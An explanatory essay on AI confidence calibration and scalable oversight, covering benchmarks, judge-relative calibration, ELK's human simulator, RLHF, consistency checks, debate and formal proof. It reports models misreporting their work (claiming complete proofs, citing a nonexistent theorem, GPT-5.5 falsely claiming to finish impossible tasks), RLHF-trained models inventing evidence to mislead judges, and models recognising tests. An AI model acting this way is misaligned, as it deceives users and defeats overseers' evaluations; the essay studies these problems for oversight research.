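
GPT-4o must have averaged at least about 77% confidence on an exam where it got 3% of the questions right, which is extreme overconfidence. The figures for the November leader are much less informative. It could have averaged 94% confidence, which is higher than GPT-4o's average could have been. It could also have been severely underconfident, although that would be surprising given how earlier models behaved.

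A falling calibration error doesn't prove that models have become more cautious. If a model states 92% confidence on every question, its error is 89 percentage points when it gets 3% of them right and 37 points when it gets 55% right. The error falls only because the model answers more questions correctly.

The second-place model must have been more cautious than that, since its average confidence was at most 66.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had almost the same accuracy but an error 31 points higher, so similarly accurate models can differ greatly in calibration. *ConfidenceBench* also found that its most accurate model was not the best calibrated. But a model could have an error of just 20% without being able to discriminate between its right and wrong answers, if it stated 66.5% confidence on every question and got 46.5% right.

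Nor have models become steadily more cautious. In April 2025, Han, Lee and colleagues noted in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* that these two models had much lower calibration errors than their predecessors. In August 2025, the leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam* included a model with 20.3% accuracy and a calibration error of 34%, so its average confidence was at most 54%. GPT-5, then in first place, had an average confidence of at most 75%. If the November 2026 leader had stated 75% on every question, its error would have been about 20%, not 39%. Its average confidence must therefore be above 75%, or the gap between its confidence and its accuracy must vary widely between questions.

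Two other problems complicate comparisons over time. Developers of newer models have had access to the public questions, so some models may have learned from the exam itself how hard its questions are. Some of the official answers are also wrong. In 2025, an investigation by the research organization FutureHouse suggested that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect, and the exam's team partly replicated the finding. When the official answer is wrong, a model that is rightly confident looks overconfident. If 10% of the official answers were wrong, a model that knew everything and always stated 100% would have a calibration error of 10%. These errors matter little for a model with 3% accuracy, but more as models improve.

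### Questions chosen because models failed them

The way the organizers chose the questions also makes models look overconfident. Suppose a model answers 1,000 difficult questions, each with 70% confidence, and gets 700 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. An exam designer then keeps only the 300 questions it got wrong. If the model gives the same answers with the same confidence, it gets none right and its calibration error is 70%.

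In practice, a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so it gets some of the 300 right the second time. Let $q$ be the model's chance of getting a particular question right on any attempt, $c$ its stated confidence, and $\mu$ its average accuracy on the full set. If the model is calibrated on the full set, its expected overconfidence when it retakes the questions it failed is

$$E[c - q \mid \text{failed}] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q) - \mathrm{Var}(c)}{1-\mu}$$

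$\mathrm{Var}(q)$ measures how much the chance of a right answer differs between questions, and $\mathrm{Var}(c)$ measures how much confidence differs. If the model always states 70% confidence and $\mathrm{Var}(q)$ is half its largest possible value, accuracy on the retained questions is 35%, so the model looks overconfident by 35 points. The effect disappears only if confidence follows every difference in $q$. Selection by failure therefore makes a model that lacks discrimination look overconfident, even if it was well calibrated before the selection.

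This filtering could explain a large part of the errors at the exam's release. Only about 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts passed the filter, so at least one model must have answered many of the rejected questions correctly. A model may have been reasonably calibrated on everything the experts submitted and still looked very poorly calibrated on the questions that remained. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* acknowledges that the low accuracies are partly by design, but argues that models should still recognize when a question is beyond them. The formula supports this argument, because a model with excellent discrimination would have lowered its confidence on the questions it failed.

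The filter did not use models released later, so it affects them less directly. But models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes, so a new model is more likely to get a question wrong if several older models did. Claude 4 Sonnet, released after the exam, still had an accuracy of 7.8% and an error of 75%.

The exam overstates the danger of overconfidence for someone who asks a chatbot a wide range of questions. It is more realistic for a scientist who uses AI only for problems that colleagues and other AI systems have already failed to solve, because the exam's questions were also chosen based on earlier failures.

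### The hard-easy effect

Models can also be overconfident on hard questions that weren't chosen because models got them wrong. The preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on six sets of questions. Average confidence was 88%, and average accuracy was 79%. The models were overconfident on logic problems from a law school admission test, where they got 58.6% right. On easier science and reading questions, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

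Psychologists call this pattern the *hard-easy effect* and have observed it in people since the 1970s. The simplest explanation is that confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does, so overconfidence grows as questions get harder, and easy questions produce underconfidence.

Science questions differ from logic problems in many ways besides difficulty, so a test called LifeEval varies difficulty and little else. It gives a model a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model then guesses the age at death and states its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official American life tables give the true probability for any guess. When the guess had to be within one year, the models averaged 34.2% confidence, but the true probability was only 9.6%. Within 20 years, they averaged 80.5% confidence, and the true probability was 92.0%. Confidence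 rose by 46 percentage points, a little more than half of the 82-point rise in the true probability.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did much better on LifeEval than ordinary chat models. The correlation between confidence and the true probability was 0.94 for the five reasoning models and 0.48 for the others. When the best achievable chance of success fell by 10 points, overconfidence rose by about 2 points in the reasoning models and 7 in the others. In Claude Haiku 3 it rose by almost 10 points, so the model's confidence hardly responded to difficulty.

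These results suggest that the hard-easy effect will shrink as models improve, but LifeEval makes difficulty unusually easy to notice. Each question states whether the guess has to be within one year or 20, whereas a model working on a research problem has to work out the difficulty itself. The models may also have seen the life tables in training. The models tested are no longer new, and the latest are from the generation of Claude Sonnet 4 and o3.

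Users who try to correct for the effect by trusting confidence less on hard problems face the same difficulty. The mathematicians behind the problems in the next test recorded roughly how much work each had taken, but that effort was a poor guide to how AI systems did. Two AI systems produced essentially flawless proofs of a result that had taken two mathematicians four to five months of serious effort, while no system came close to proving one that had taken about two weeks of part-time work.

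### First Proof

The First Proof project tests AI systems on problems that mathematicians have solved in their own research but not yet published, so no model can have read the answers. The first round, in February 2026, used ten questions from *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026). The public had about a week to try them before the organizers released the solutions. The organizers didn't grade the attempts, so that round has no official count of correct proofs.

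The second round, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), was much stricter. The organizers themselves ran four systems on ten new problems, without human help during the runs. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three, from academic teams, were programs that call publicly available models many times to draft and check a proof. Two or three expert referees graded each proof without knowing which system had written it, and the editors then gave it one of four verdicts. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

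The last column counts the failed proofs that, according to the editors' summaries, openly admitted to being incomplete.

| System | Proofs submitted | Passed | Needed major revisions | Rejected | Failures that admitted a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich, Aarhus) | 9 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 10 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 10 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
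| Momus (Princeton) | 10 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| All | 39 | 17 | 3 | 19 | 5 |

At least one system solved seven of the ten problems, which is impressive for unpublished research. But 22 of the 39 proofs failed, and no system had to state how likely its proof was to be right. Without those probabilities, nobody can calculate any system's calibration error, Brier score or AUROC.

The wording of the proofs is a rough substitute measure of confidence, since hedging expresses doubt. Five of the 22 failed proofs included an admission of a gap. If the other 34 proofs were all presented as complete, half of them were correct. An admission was therefore a useful warning, but the lack of one was weak evidence that a proof was correct. Even the admissions are hard to interpret, because technical faults affected the Momus run and its software inserted disclaimers into some outputs.

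The instructions may also have affected how often the systems admitted failure. OpenAI supplied a prompt instructing ChatGPT 5.5 Pro not to return an answer until it had a complete proof. According to the summaries, the model did not admit a gap in any of its five failed attempts. On one geometry problem, it cited an earlier paper for a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, but the paper contains no such theorem. The same model might have behaved very differently if prompted to give the probability of an error.

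Careful writing did not indicate that a proof was correct either. The referees repeatedly found that proofs covered routine steps in great detail but rushed the hardest ones, sometimes with a remark that the claim followed from "standard arguments". In one rejected proof about random processes, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro claimed a complete result but misquoted a theorem at the decisive step. The proof needed the theorem to hold everywhere, but it holds only almost everywhere. The editors thought a non-expert would have trouble finding this error.

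The value of an AI proof therefore depends heavily on whether the person receiving it can check it. A specialist who can may reasonably try a system that succeeds half the time, because they lose only the time spent reading a failed proof, which may contain a useful idea. Someone who can't would have to rely on the system's confidence, which nobody measured.

The only probabilities in the report came from people. The people who wrote a problem about matroids, a type of combinatorial structure, estimated that a sufficiently advanced system had a 60–70% chance of finding the right approach and a 40–50% chance of verifying it properly. All four systems failed. If their attempts had been independent, the 40–50% estimate would imply a 6–13% chance of all four failing. But three of the systems relied mainly on the same OpenAI model, so the result is weak evidence about how well calibrated the estimates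 were.

Recording the systems' confidence would have been easy and informative. If they had stated 90% confidence in every proof, the gap would have been 46 points, since only 44% passed. Because the systems all worked on the same ten problems, the 39 proofs may provide little more information than ten independent cases would. The sampling error would then be about 16 points, still small enough for a 46-point gap to be clear.

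A success rate from First Proof also can't be applied directly to open problems. The organizers chose problems that several leading models had failed in short preliminary tests, which could make the systems look worse, though this filter removed only two candidates. On the other hand, every problem had a known proof of at most eight pages. An open problem may need a much longer proof, or the statement may be false.

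The results partly support both critics and defenders of deference. Systems tended to do best when a problem resembled published work. Three of them solved a problem about Möbius bands by adapting its author's earlier proof, usually without proper credit. Defenders would expect this of a new problem with familiar parts. But success wasn't limited to close imitation. ProofCouncil also solved the problem about random processes, using an approach that differed from the human one and impressed the referees.

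### Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, and a public database tracks which are still open. Google DeepMind tested AI on 700 conjectures that the database listed as open. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a review of AI in mathematics, an AI system screened the candidate solutions and human experts then judged the results. They classified 13 problems as resolved. The AI had independently found apparently new solutions to five of them and located existing solutions to the other eight in the literature.

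Thirteen out of 700 is less than 2%, but that rate doesn't measure how far to trust the system when it claims a proof. We would need to know what share of the proofs accepted by the AI screening the experts confirmed. The system would be quite reliable if the screening had accepted 20 proofs, but very unreliable if it had accepted 200. Measuring calibration would also require a stated probability for each accepted proof, which the counts of solved problems don't include.

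The Erdős results also show that a correct proof is not necessarily a new one. Of the 13 problems that the experts considered resolved, only five seemed to have new solutions. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems, and a system called Aristotle translated them into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), these problems are generally regarded as low-hanging fruit. One of them, number 397, turned out to have appeared in a 2012 selection test for China's International Mathematical Olympiad team. The formal check gave strong evidence that the proofs were correct, but no evidence that they were new. A system could therefore be well calibrated about whether its proofs are correct and still be badly overconfident about whether they are new.

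### Proofs that developers choose to publish

If a developer publishes a large collection of proofs by its model, readers may see only the ones that passed the developer's own checks. This can make the model look more reliable than it is. *Humanity's Last Exam* can have the opposite effect, because it kept questions that models failed. Suppose a model attempts 1,000 problems, states 80% confidence in every proof, and is right on 400. The developer's checks remove 90% of the wrong proofs and 5% of the right ones. That leaves 380 correct proofs and 60 incorrect ones, so 86% of the published proofs are correct. The model looks slightly underconfident on the published proofs, but it was overconfident by 40 percentage points across all 1,000.

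A mathematician who gave this model a new problem would get an unfiltered proof. If the problem was about as hard as the original 1,000, the proof would have a 40% chance of being correct, regardless of how good the published collection looked.

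## Tasks whose answers people cannot check

On some tasks, even careful experts make mistakes that nobody notices. Mathematical proofs are easier to check, because mathematicians can usually settle whether one is correct, given enough time. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses tasks that have no clear standard for a good answer and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Its main example is estimating the probability that a new AI system is secretly pursuing goals of its own. Developers can't safely test the estimate by releasing the system, because a wrong estimate could be catastrophic.

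Anyone scoring answers on such tasks has to use fallible judges' verdicts as the ground truth. The resulting calibration figure measures how well the system's confidence matches how often the judges mark it right, which may be quite different from how often it is right.

### Calibrated to the judges

Suppose a model answers 1,000 hard questions and gets 600 right. Human judges accept all 600, but also 300 of the 400 wrong answers, because they can't see what is wrong with them. A developer then trains the model's confidence on the 900 acceptances and 100 rejections, and the model learns to state 90% confidence in every answer. Its calibration error is zero when measured against the judges' verdicts, but only 60% of its answers are correct, so it is overconfident by 30 points.

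No one can detect this error from the labels, because the 300 wrong answers have the same label as the 600 right ones. Collecting ten times as many verdicts from the same judges would only confirm the 90%. The model has *judge-relative calibration*, meaning its confidence matches how often the judges accept its answers.

A proper scoring rule doesn't solve the problem, because it rewards a model for predicting whatever labels the developer uses. The table gives the Brier scores of four ways of stating confidence in the same 1,000 answers (lower is better):

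| Stated confidence | Score against the verdicts | Score against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 90% for every answer | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 60% for every answer | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 100% for right answers, 0% for wrong ones | 0.30 | 0 |
| 100% for right answers, 75% for wrong ones | 0.075 | 0.225 |

A model that knew exactly which answers were right, and stated its confidence accordingly, would get the worst score from the judges. To get the best score, it would have to state how likely the judges were to accept each answer.

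Disagreement among judges can reveal that some of their answers are wrong, but judges who share a blind spot will agree on the same wrong answers. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes a gender-prediction task on which language models far outperform people. The human labels were perfectly consistent, but only 60% were correct on the test set.

If we knew how often the judges made each kind of mistake, we could correct for it. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give the formula. Let $\theta$ be the model's true accuracy, $s$ the share of right answers that the judges accept, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that they accept. The overall acceptance rate $q$ is then

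$$q = s\,\theta + f\,(1-\theta), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

In the example, $q$ is 0.9, $s$ is 1 and $f$ is 0.75, which gives the correct accuracy of 60%. But to estimate $s$ and $f$, we need a representative sample of the answers we want to evaluate, and we need to know which of them are right. We have no such sample for tasks that nobody can check. We could measure the judges on easier questions instead, but they probably make fewer mistakes there. If they accept only 20% of wrong answers to easy questions, the formula gives an accuracy of 87.5%, so 27.5 points of the 30-point error remain.

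Choi and colleagues also tested language models as judges, on exam questions with known answers. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers to one exam. GPT-5.5 got about 80% of the questions right, so a judge that accepted every answer would have done almost as well. Even in an idealized calculation, measuring and correcting Claude's errors would take four times as many human-checked answers as estimating GPT-5.5's accuracy directly.

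In some cases, people can measure accuracy without knowing the right answers. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses experts who each know one narrow field and can only rule out a wrong option, as when a heart specialist can say that a patient's illness is not heart disease. Suppose every question has $K$ options and an expert rules out one of the wrong ones at random. If the model's answer is wrong, the expert will rule it out one time in $K-1$. So if experts rule out the model's answer on a share $r$ of the questions, its accuracy is

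$$\theta = 1 - (K-1)\,r$$

With four options and an $r$ of 10%, accuracy is 70%. Researchers could measure calibration against the truth by applying the formula separately to answers at each confidence level. The method requires a fixed list of options that includes the right one, and experts who are reliable about what they rule out. It therefore suits a difficult diagnosis much better than an open-ended judgment about whether an AI system is safe.

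### What is true and what people would believe

A model that learns from human judgments could learn either to report what is true or to predict what people would believe. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain the difference with the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond and has defences operated by an AI system. The system predicts what the security camera will show after each possible plan, and chooses a plan whose predicted footage looks good to people. The footage would also look good if a robber replaced the diamond with a fake or tampered with the camera. To predict the footage correctly, the system must somehow take the tampering into account, even though it never appears on screen.

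Christiano and colleagues ask how to train an additional part of the system, the *reporter*, to answer questions truthfully, such as whether the diamond is still there. An obvious method is to train it on simple scenarios in which people are sure of the answer, but two different reporters would do equally well in that training. A *direct translator* converts the system's information about the room into terms that people understand. A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the plan. Their answers are identical in simple scenarios, so the training data can't favour either one. They differ only when the footage would fool a person, in which case the human simulator gives the fooled person's answer. If the people who label the training data make any mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces them.

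In the example with 1,000 answers, the direct translator states 100% for right answers and 0% for wrong ones, which earns it the worst score from the judges. A human simulator that could predict every verdict would state 100% for the 900 accepted answers and 0% for the rest. Scored against the labels, it would have perfect calibration and discrimination, although a third of the answers it rated 100% would be wrong.

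Christiano and colleagues were looking for a method that works even in the worst case, so they rejected a proposal if they found one plausible way it could fail. They don't claim that training would produce a human simulator. Several proposals failed this way, including one to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the system's internal state, since a direct translator's answers depend on that state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a reporter could earn this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations that a person would consider possible. Its answers would vary more without becoming more truthful. These arguments are good reasons not to assume that a model's confidence reflects the truth, but we can't infer from them how likely it is to reflect human belief instead.

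### Training on human approval

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They usually train a *reward model* to predict how people will rate an answer, then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes wrong answers more convincing. The researchers asked people to judge answers a model gave before and after the training. The judges had three minutes for each question about a long story and ten minutes for each computer program.

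| Task | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model made for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. In the stories task, the trained model invented or selectively quoted evidence and made more consistent arguments for wrong answers. Its programs were harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the judges wrote.

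If training has this effect, it also undermines the correction for judges' mistakes, because $f$ rises as the model learns. Suppose that half of a model's answers are right and the judges accept 80% of those. If $f$ has risen from 41.0% to 65.1%, they accept about 73% of all answers. A developer who used the old value of $f$ would calculate an accuracy of 81% instead of the true 50%.

Later work has cast serious doubt on the size of the effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it had cut the stories too short. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model hadn't seen the stories at all. When they repeated one of the three experiments with full stories, a newer model and a few other changes, training raised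 accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again, the newer model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose.

They did not repeat the tests with human judges, and they accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Still, their findings make the original percentages weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. The faulty experiment is relevant to tasks that people can't check, because the reward model could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones and could reward only how convincing they sounded. But the model being trained usually lacked the information to answer correctly too, whereas a superhuman system might have it.

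Other studies have found similar effects. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), more than 80% of a model's answers received the highest rating after RLHF, a 48% increase. In a test based on a marketplace, the training also led to more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded models only for changing a listener's belief. With a stubborn listener, the number of invented claims rose from about one per conversation to more than six after 100 training steps. A judge who can't tell whether an argument is sound may end up rewarding much the same thing, though few developers would do so deliberately.

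### Answers that contradict one another

People can sometimes find mistakes in answers that they couldn't check individually. If a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of getting past the group stage, at least one forecast is wrong, because a team can't win the tournament without getting past the group stage. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) turned this idea into a general method in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. The researcher finds questions whose right answers must be related in a known way, then tests whether the model's answers are related in that way.

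They applied it to Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human. Leela rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who should win if there are no pawns and castling is impossible. Yet doing so changed Leela's rating by more than 0.1 in 6.1% of 200,000 such positions, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. A beginner could recognize these errors, although no human could reliably say which rating was wrong. A search for bad cases found up to nine times as many large errors as random sampling.

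The language models available in 2023 were much less consistent as forecasters. Fluri and colleagues checked, for example, whether the probabilities that an event would and wouldn't happen added up to 100%, and whether rewording a question changed the forecast. The table shows how often the models' answers failed each check by a wide margin. The last column shows GPT-4's results when the researchers told it to consider each question together with its opposite.

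| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4, told to consider the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| The same question reworded | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Quantities that can only rise or only fall | 42.0% | 16.0% | not tested |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The instruction nearly eliminated the failures it targeted, but the model did slightly worse on the other two checks. So a model can learn to pass one test of consistency without becoming more consistent in general.

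These models are now old, and the best current ones are far more consistent. But passing a check is much weaker evidence than failing one. Suppose a model gives an event probability $a$ and its opposite probability $b$, and the true probability of the event is $p$. Then

$$|a-p| + |b-(1-p)| \;\ge\; |a+b-1|$$

If the model gives an event a 70% chance of happening and a 50% chance of not happening, the two errors must add up to at least 20 points. If it gives 90% and 10%, the minimum is zero, but the event's true probability could be 60%, and both answers would then be wrong by 30 points. Consistency checks therefore put a lower limit on a model's errors but no upper limit. More checks don't change this, because any set of probabilities that follows the laws of probability will pass all of them, whether or not it is accurate. Potash's tests showed that current models can give consistent but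 inaccurate answers.

A human simulator would also pass whenever the people it imitated held consistent beliefs. For example, someone fooled by the SmartVault footage will give three consistent answers that may all be false: the diamond is there, nobody has stolen it, and the camera is working.

### From easy tasks to hard ones

Researchers can also train a system on tasks that people can check and hope that it will do well on tasks they can't. To study this, they need an imitation of the real problem in which the right answers are known. As *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) explains, Burns and colleagues created one in 2023 by having a small model supervise a larger one. The small model plays the part of the human judge. It labels a set of questions, with some mistakes, and the larger model learns from those labels. Researchers then calculate the *performance gap recovered*:

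$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{large model taught by small} - \text{small model}}{\text{large model taught with true answers} - \text{small model}}$$

Each term is an accuracy. If the small model gets 60% right, the large model gets 75% after learning from it, and the large model would have got 90% after learning from true answers, the PGR is 0.5. A positive value means the large model did better than the small model that taught it. This is encouraging for human oversight, but nobody can calculate the PGR on a task whose true answers are unknown.

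The method is also less reliable when the teacher labels unfamiliar material. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained a small model on ordinary photographs and had it label distorted ones for a larger model. For 11 of 19 kinds of distortion, the larger model was less accurate than its teacher. They got much better results by using several teachers and letting the larger model learn how much weight to give each one. It usually gave the most weight to the best teacher, although it was given no information about their accuracy. But this approach needs at least one fairly good teacher, and people may not have one for a superhuman task.

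Studies that train a model on easy questions and test it on hard ones have given mixed results. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Hase and colleagues in which training on easy questions worked almost as well as training on hard ones. In the same year, Sun and colleagues found that reward models could apply what they had learned from easy tasks to hard ones, even when the models that produced the answers did not.

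Kordi and colleagues ranked the questions in six sets by how thousands of language models had done on them, then divided each set into ten levels of difficulty. Training a model on one level helped most on neighbouring levels and less on more distant ones, and sometimes it made the model do worse. People's judgments of difficulty were a poor guide to which questions are hard for models. In one set of mathematics problems, those with more steps tended to be harder for models (a correlation of 0.49), but in another there was almost no relation (−0.08). So people may not know how much a new task differs in difficulty, for a model, from the ones they have checked.

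The form of a task can matter more than its difficulty. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that most ways of training on easy problems helped models solve harder problems in the same form. When the same procedure appeared in a different form, the benefit was almost zero or negative.

Most of these studies measured accuracy, so they provide little evidence about whether confidence carries over. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested confidence directly by mixing solutions to mathematics problems with political statements that have no objectively right answer. A good method would give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to incorrect ones, and intermediate scores to the political statements. None of the methods tested did this reliably,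 whether they learned from easy labelled examples or used no labels.

The methods also failed when something in the text stood out more than the truth did. In one test, the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random, which made the methods worse at identifying the correct one. This resembles the worry about human simulators, because a method meant to find the truth can find somebody's opinion instead. Combining several methods helped only partly. These experiments used Llama 3.1 models that answered without reasoning first, so current systems might do better. A political opinion also differs from a factual question that is too hard for the model.

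A deeper problem, according to Bowkis and colleagues, is that nobody can directly measure whether a skill has carried over to a task that nobody can score. They suggest that researchers could either develop a theory that reliably predicts when skills carry over or find better ways to judge the hard task itself, such as having AI systems debate it or dividing it into parts that people can check. Meanwhile, researchers can test methods on tasks that specialists can judge but other people can't. A method that fails on these tasks is unlikely to work on harder ones, but a method that succeeds may still fail where nobody knows the answer.

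There is already evidence that models claim success on tasks they can't do. Bowkis and colleagues cite a finding by OpenAI that GPT-5.5 falsely reported completing impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples. OpenAI could count these false claims only because it knew the tasks were impossible.

### Models that recognize a test

A track record can also mislead if the model behaves differently in tests and in real use, and tests often contain clues that they are tests. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI researcher that designs a test for hidden goals and gives the file a name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. They add that models can detect much subtler clues, which a human reviewer might not think to look for.

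Suppose a model is right 90% of the time when it states 90% confidence in a test, but only 60% of the time when it states 90% in real use. If it recognizes every test, its record will show perfect calibration, however many answers researchers score. If it recognizes a share $d$ of the tests and treats the rest as real use, the record will show a gap of

$$(1-d) \times 30 \text{ points}$$

With a $d$ of 95%, the gap is only 1.5 points. The sampling error on 1,000 answers is about 1 point, so researchers would probably dismiss the gap as noise.

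This can happen even if the model isn't deceptive. A developer might train it to be cautious by using exam questions, which are short, self-contained and have one right answer. The model could learn to be cautious about questions that look like exam questions but remain overconfident when a user sends a long, untidy request. This is an ordinary failure to generalize, but it is harder to detect than most because the model will also be cautious on any new test that resembles an exam.

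The best remedy is to score answers from real use. Weather services can do this because they learn within days whether each forecast was right. On tasks whose answers people can't check, the scores have to come from tests instead. Researchers can make those tests look more like real requests, but they would also need evidence that the model can't distinguish them from real requests.

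## What oversight can rely on instead

If people can't trust a system's confidence on new kinds of question, they can try to make decisions that barely depend on it. A mathematician who can check a proof doesn't need to know how sure its author was. Some researchers therefore want oversight to rely on evidence about the answer itself, or on limits to the harm a wrong answer can do. They would use stated confidence only to help decide what to check first. They don't have to settle whether calibration carries over to new cases, but every substitute for confidence has drawbacks and still involves an assumption about those cases.

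### Formal proof

If the checker for a formal language such as Lean accepts a proof, the statement follows from the axioms, barring a bug in the checker. This holds however new the problem is and however the AI system found the proof. A system that is right one time in a hundred can still be useful, because the checker rejects the other 99 attempts.

The main difficulty is writing the question in a formal language, which nobody knows how to do for most questions. For example, no one can write a formal statement of "this vaccine is safe" that captures what a doctor means by it.

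Even when a requirement can be stated formally, the formal statement may not match what people intended. Suppose a developer asks for a program that sorts a list, with a proof that the output is always in ascending order. A program that returns an empty list every time meets this requirement, and its proof will be valid. The developer also needed to require that the output contain the same items as the input. In mathematics, the mismatch can be harder to notice. For example, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one in Lean gives zero, so the familiar rule that $(a-b)+b=a$ fails when $b$ is larger than $a$.

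These mistakes matter more when a system tries many hard problems, because a badly written statement is often easier to prove. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 formal statements contain such a mistake, and that a system proves 80% of those but only 1% of the other 980. It will produce about 26 valid proofs, 16 of which prove the wrong statement. But a person then has to read only those 26 statements, which are usually much shorter than the proofs.

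A proof about the physical world also depends on a description of that world. If the description leaves out temperature, as both hypotheses about the steel cable did, a proof that a bridge will hold doesn't show that it will hold in freezing weather.

### Direct experiment

An experiment can score an AI system's answer to a new question. If the system proposes a new catalyst, chemists can make it and see whether it works. This takes time and materials, and a positive result can be misleading if few of the proposals work. Suppose that 5 of 100 proposed catalysts work, and that a test passes 80% of the working ones and 5% of the others. About nine will pass, but only four of those will work. If the chemists repeat the test on those nine and the errors are independent, about 93% of the ones that pass again will work.

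An experiment doesn't completely remove the need to know how accurate the system is. If half of the proposals worked, 94% of those that passed a single test would actually work. But chemists can learn the system's accuracy from the test results, without relying on its stated confidence.

The remaining assumption is that future cases will resemble the tested ones. The results of a drug trial in adults may not apply to children, and a one-year trial can't detect a side effect that takes ten years to appear. Some experiments are also too dangerous to run, such as releasing an AI system to see whether it has hidden goals.

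### Decomposition and debate

When people can neither prove nor test an answer, they may still be able to check parts of it. *Decomposition* divides a question into smaller ones until each is easy enough for a person to judge. But there can be too many parts to check. If every claim rests on ten others, an argument six levels deep has a million claims at the bottom.

In a *debate*, a person has to judge only one of those claims. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this method in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue about an answer, and the winner's reward equals the loser's penalty. In the recursive version, the debate works like this:

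1. The first debater gives an answer and the claims that support it.
2. If the answer is wrong but follows from the claims, at least one claim must be false. The second debater picks a false one.
3. The first debater supports that claim with smaller claims, and the second debater again picks a false one.
4. When the disputed claim is simple enough, a person judges it, and that judgment decides the debate.

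*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that writes a large change to a program. A second system objects that one function returns the wrong value. The first traces the function step by step, and the second disputes a step that uses a software library. Eventually they disagree only about which version of the library is installed. A person can check the version without understanding the rest of the code.

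Irving and colleagues proved that a judge with limited computing power can use such a debate to settle problems far too complex for the judge to solve alone. The proof assumes the judge is right about the simple claims and both debaters have unlimited computing power. The second assumption is a serious weakness, because a real debater may know an argument is wrong but be unable to find the mistake. Suppose a wrong answer rests on 100 claims, only one of them is false, and neither debater can work out which. The debater challenging the answer can only pick a claim at random, so the debater defending it will win 99% of the time.

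This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*, and it arose naturally in earlier experiments. One solution is to make the debaters write out the whole argument in a form people can check, but this gives up the main advantage of debate.

### The prover and the estimator

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the second debater's job. One system, the *prover*, divides the argument into claims, and the other, the *estimator*, gives each claim a probability. The prover must then choose a claim and say whether its probability is too high or too low, and they debate that claim further. The estimator only has to give probabilities that the prover can't show to be wrong, instead of finding the false claim.

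In the example with 100 claims, the estimator can give each claim a 99% chance of being true. The prover doesn't know which one is false either, so it can't reliably identify a mistake in those figures. 100 claims that are each 99% likely don't establish a conclusion that depends on all of them being true, so the wrong answer no longer wins.

The drawback is that a correct argument of the same form also fails. To succeed, an argument has to be *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its claims have little effect on whether its conclusion is true. For example, if two arguments each have 100 claims that are 99% likely to be true, then on average one claim in each is false. If the first argument's conclusion needs all 100 claims, it could be false every time. If the second's needs only any 80 of them, at least 21 claims must be false for it to fail, and the chance of that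 is at most 1 in 21, or about 5%, even if the errors are related. A software developer might therefore do better to offer many overlapping tests than one long chain of reasoning in which every step matters.

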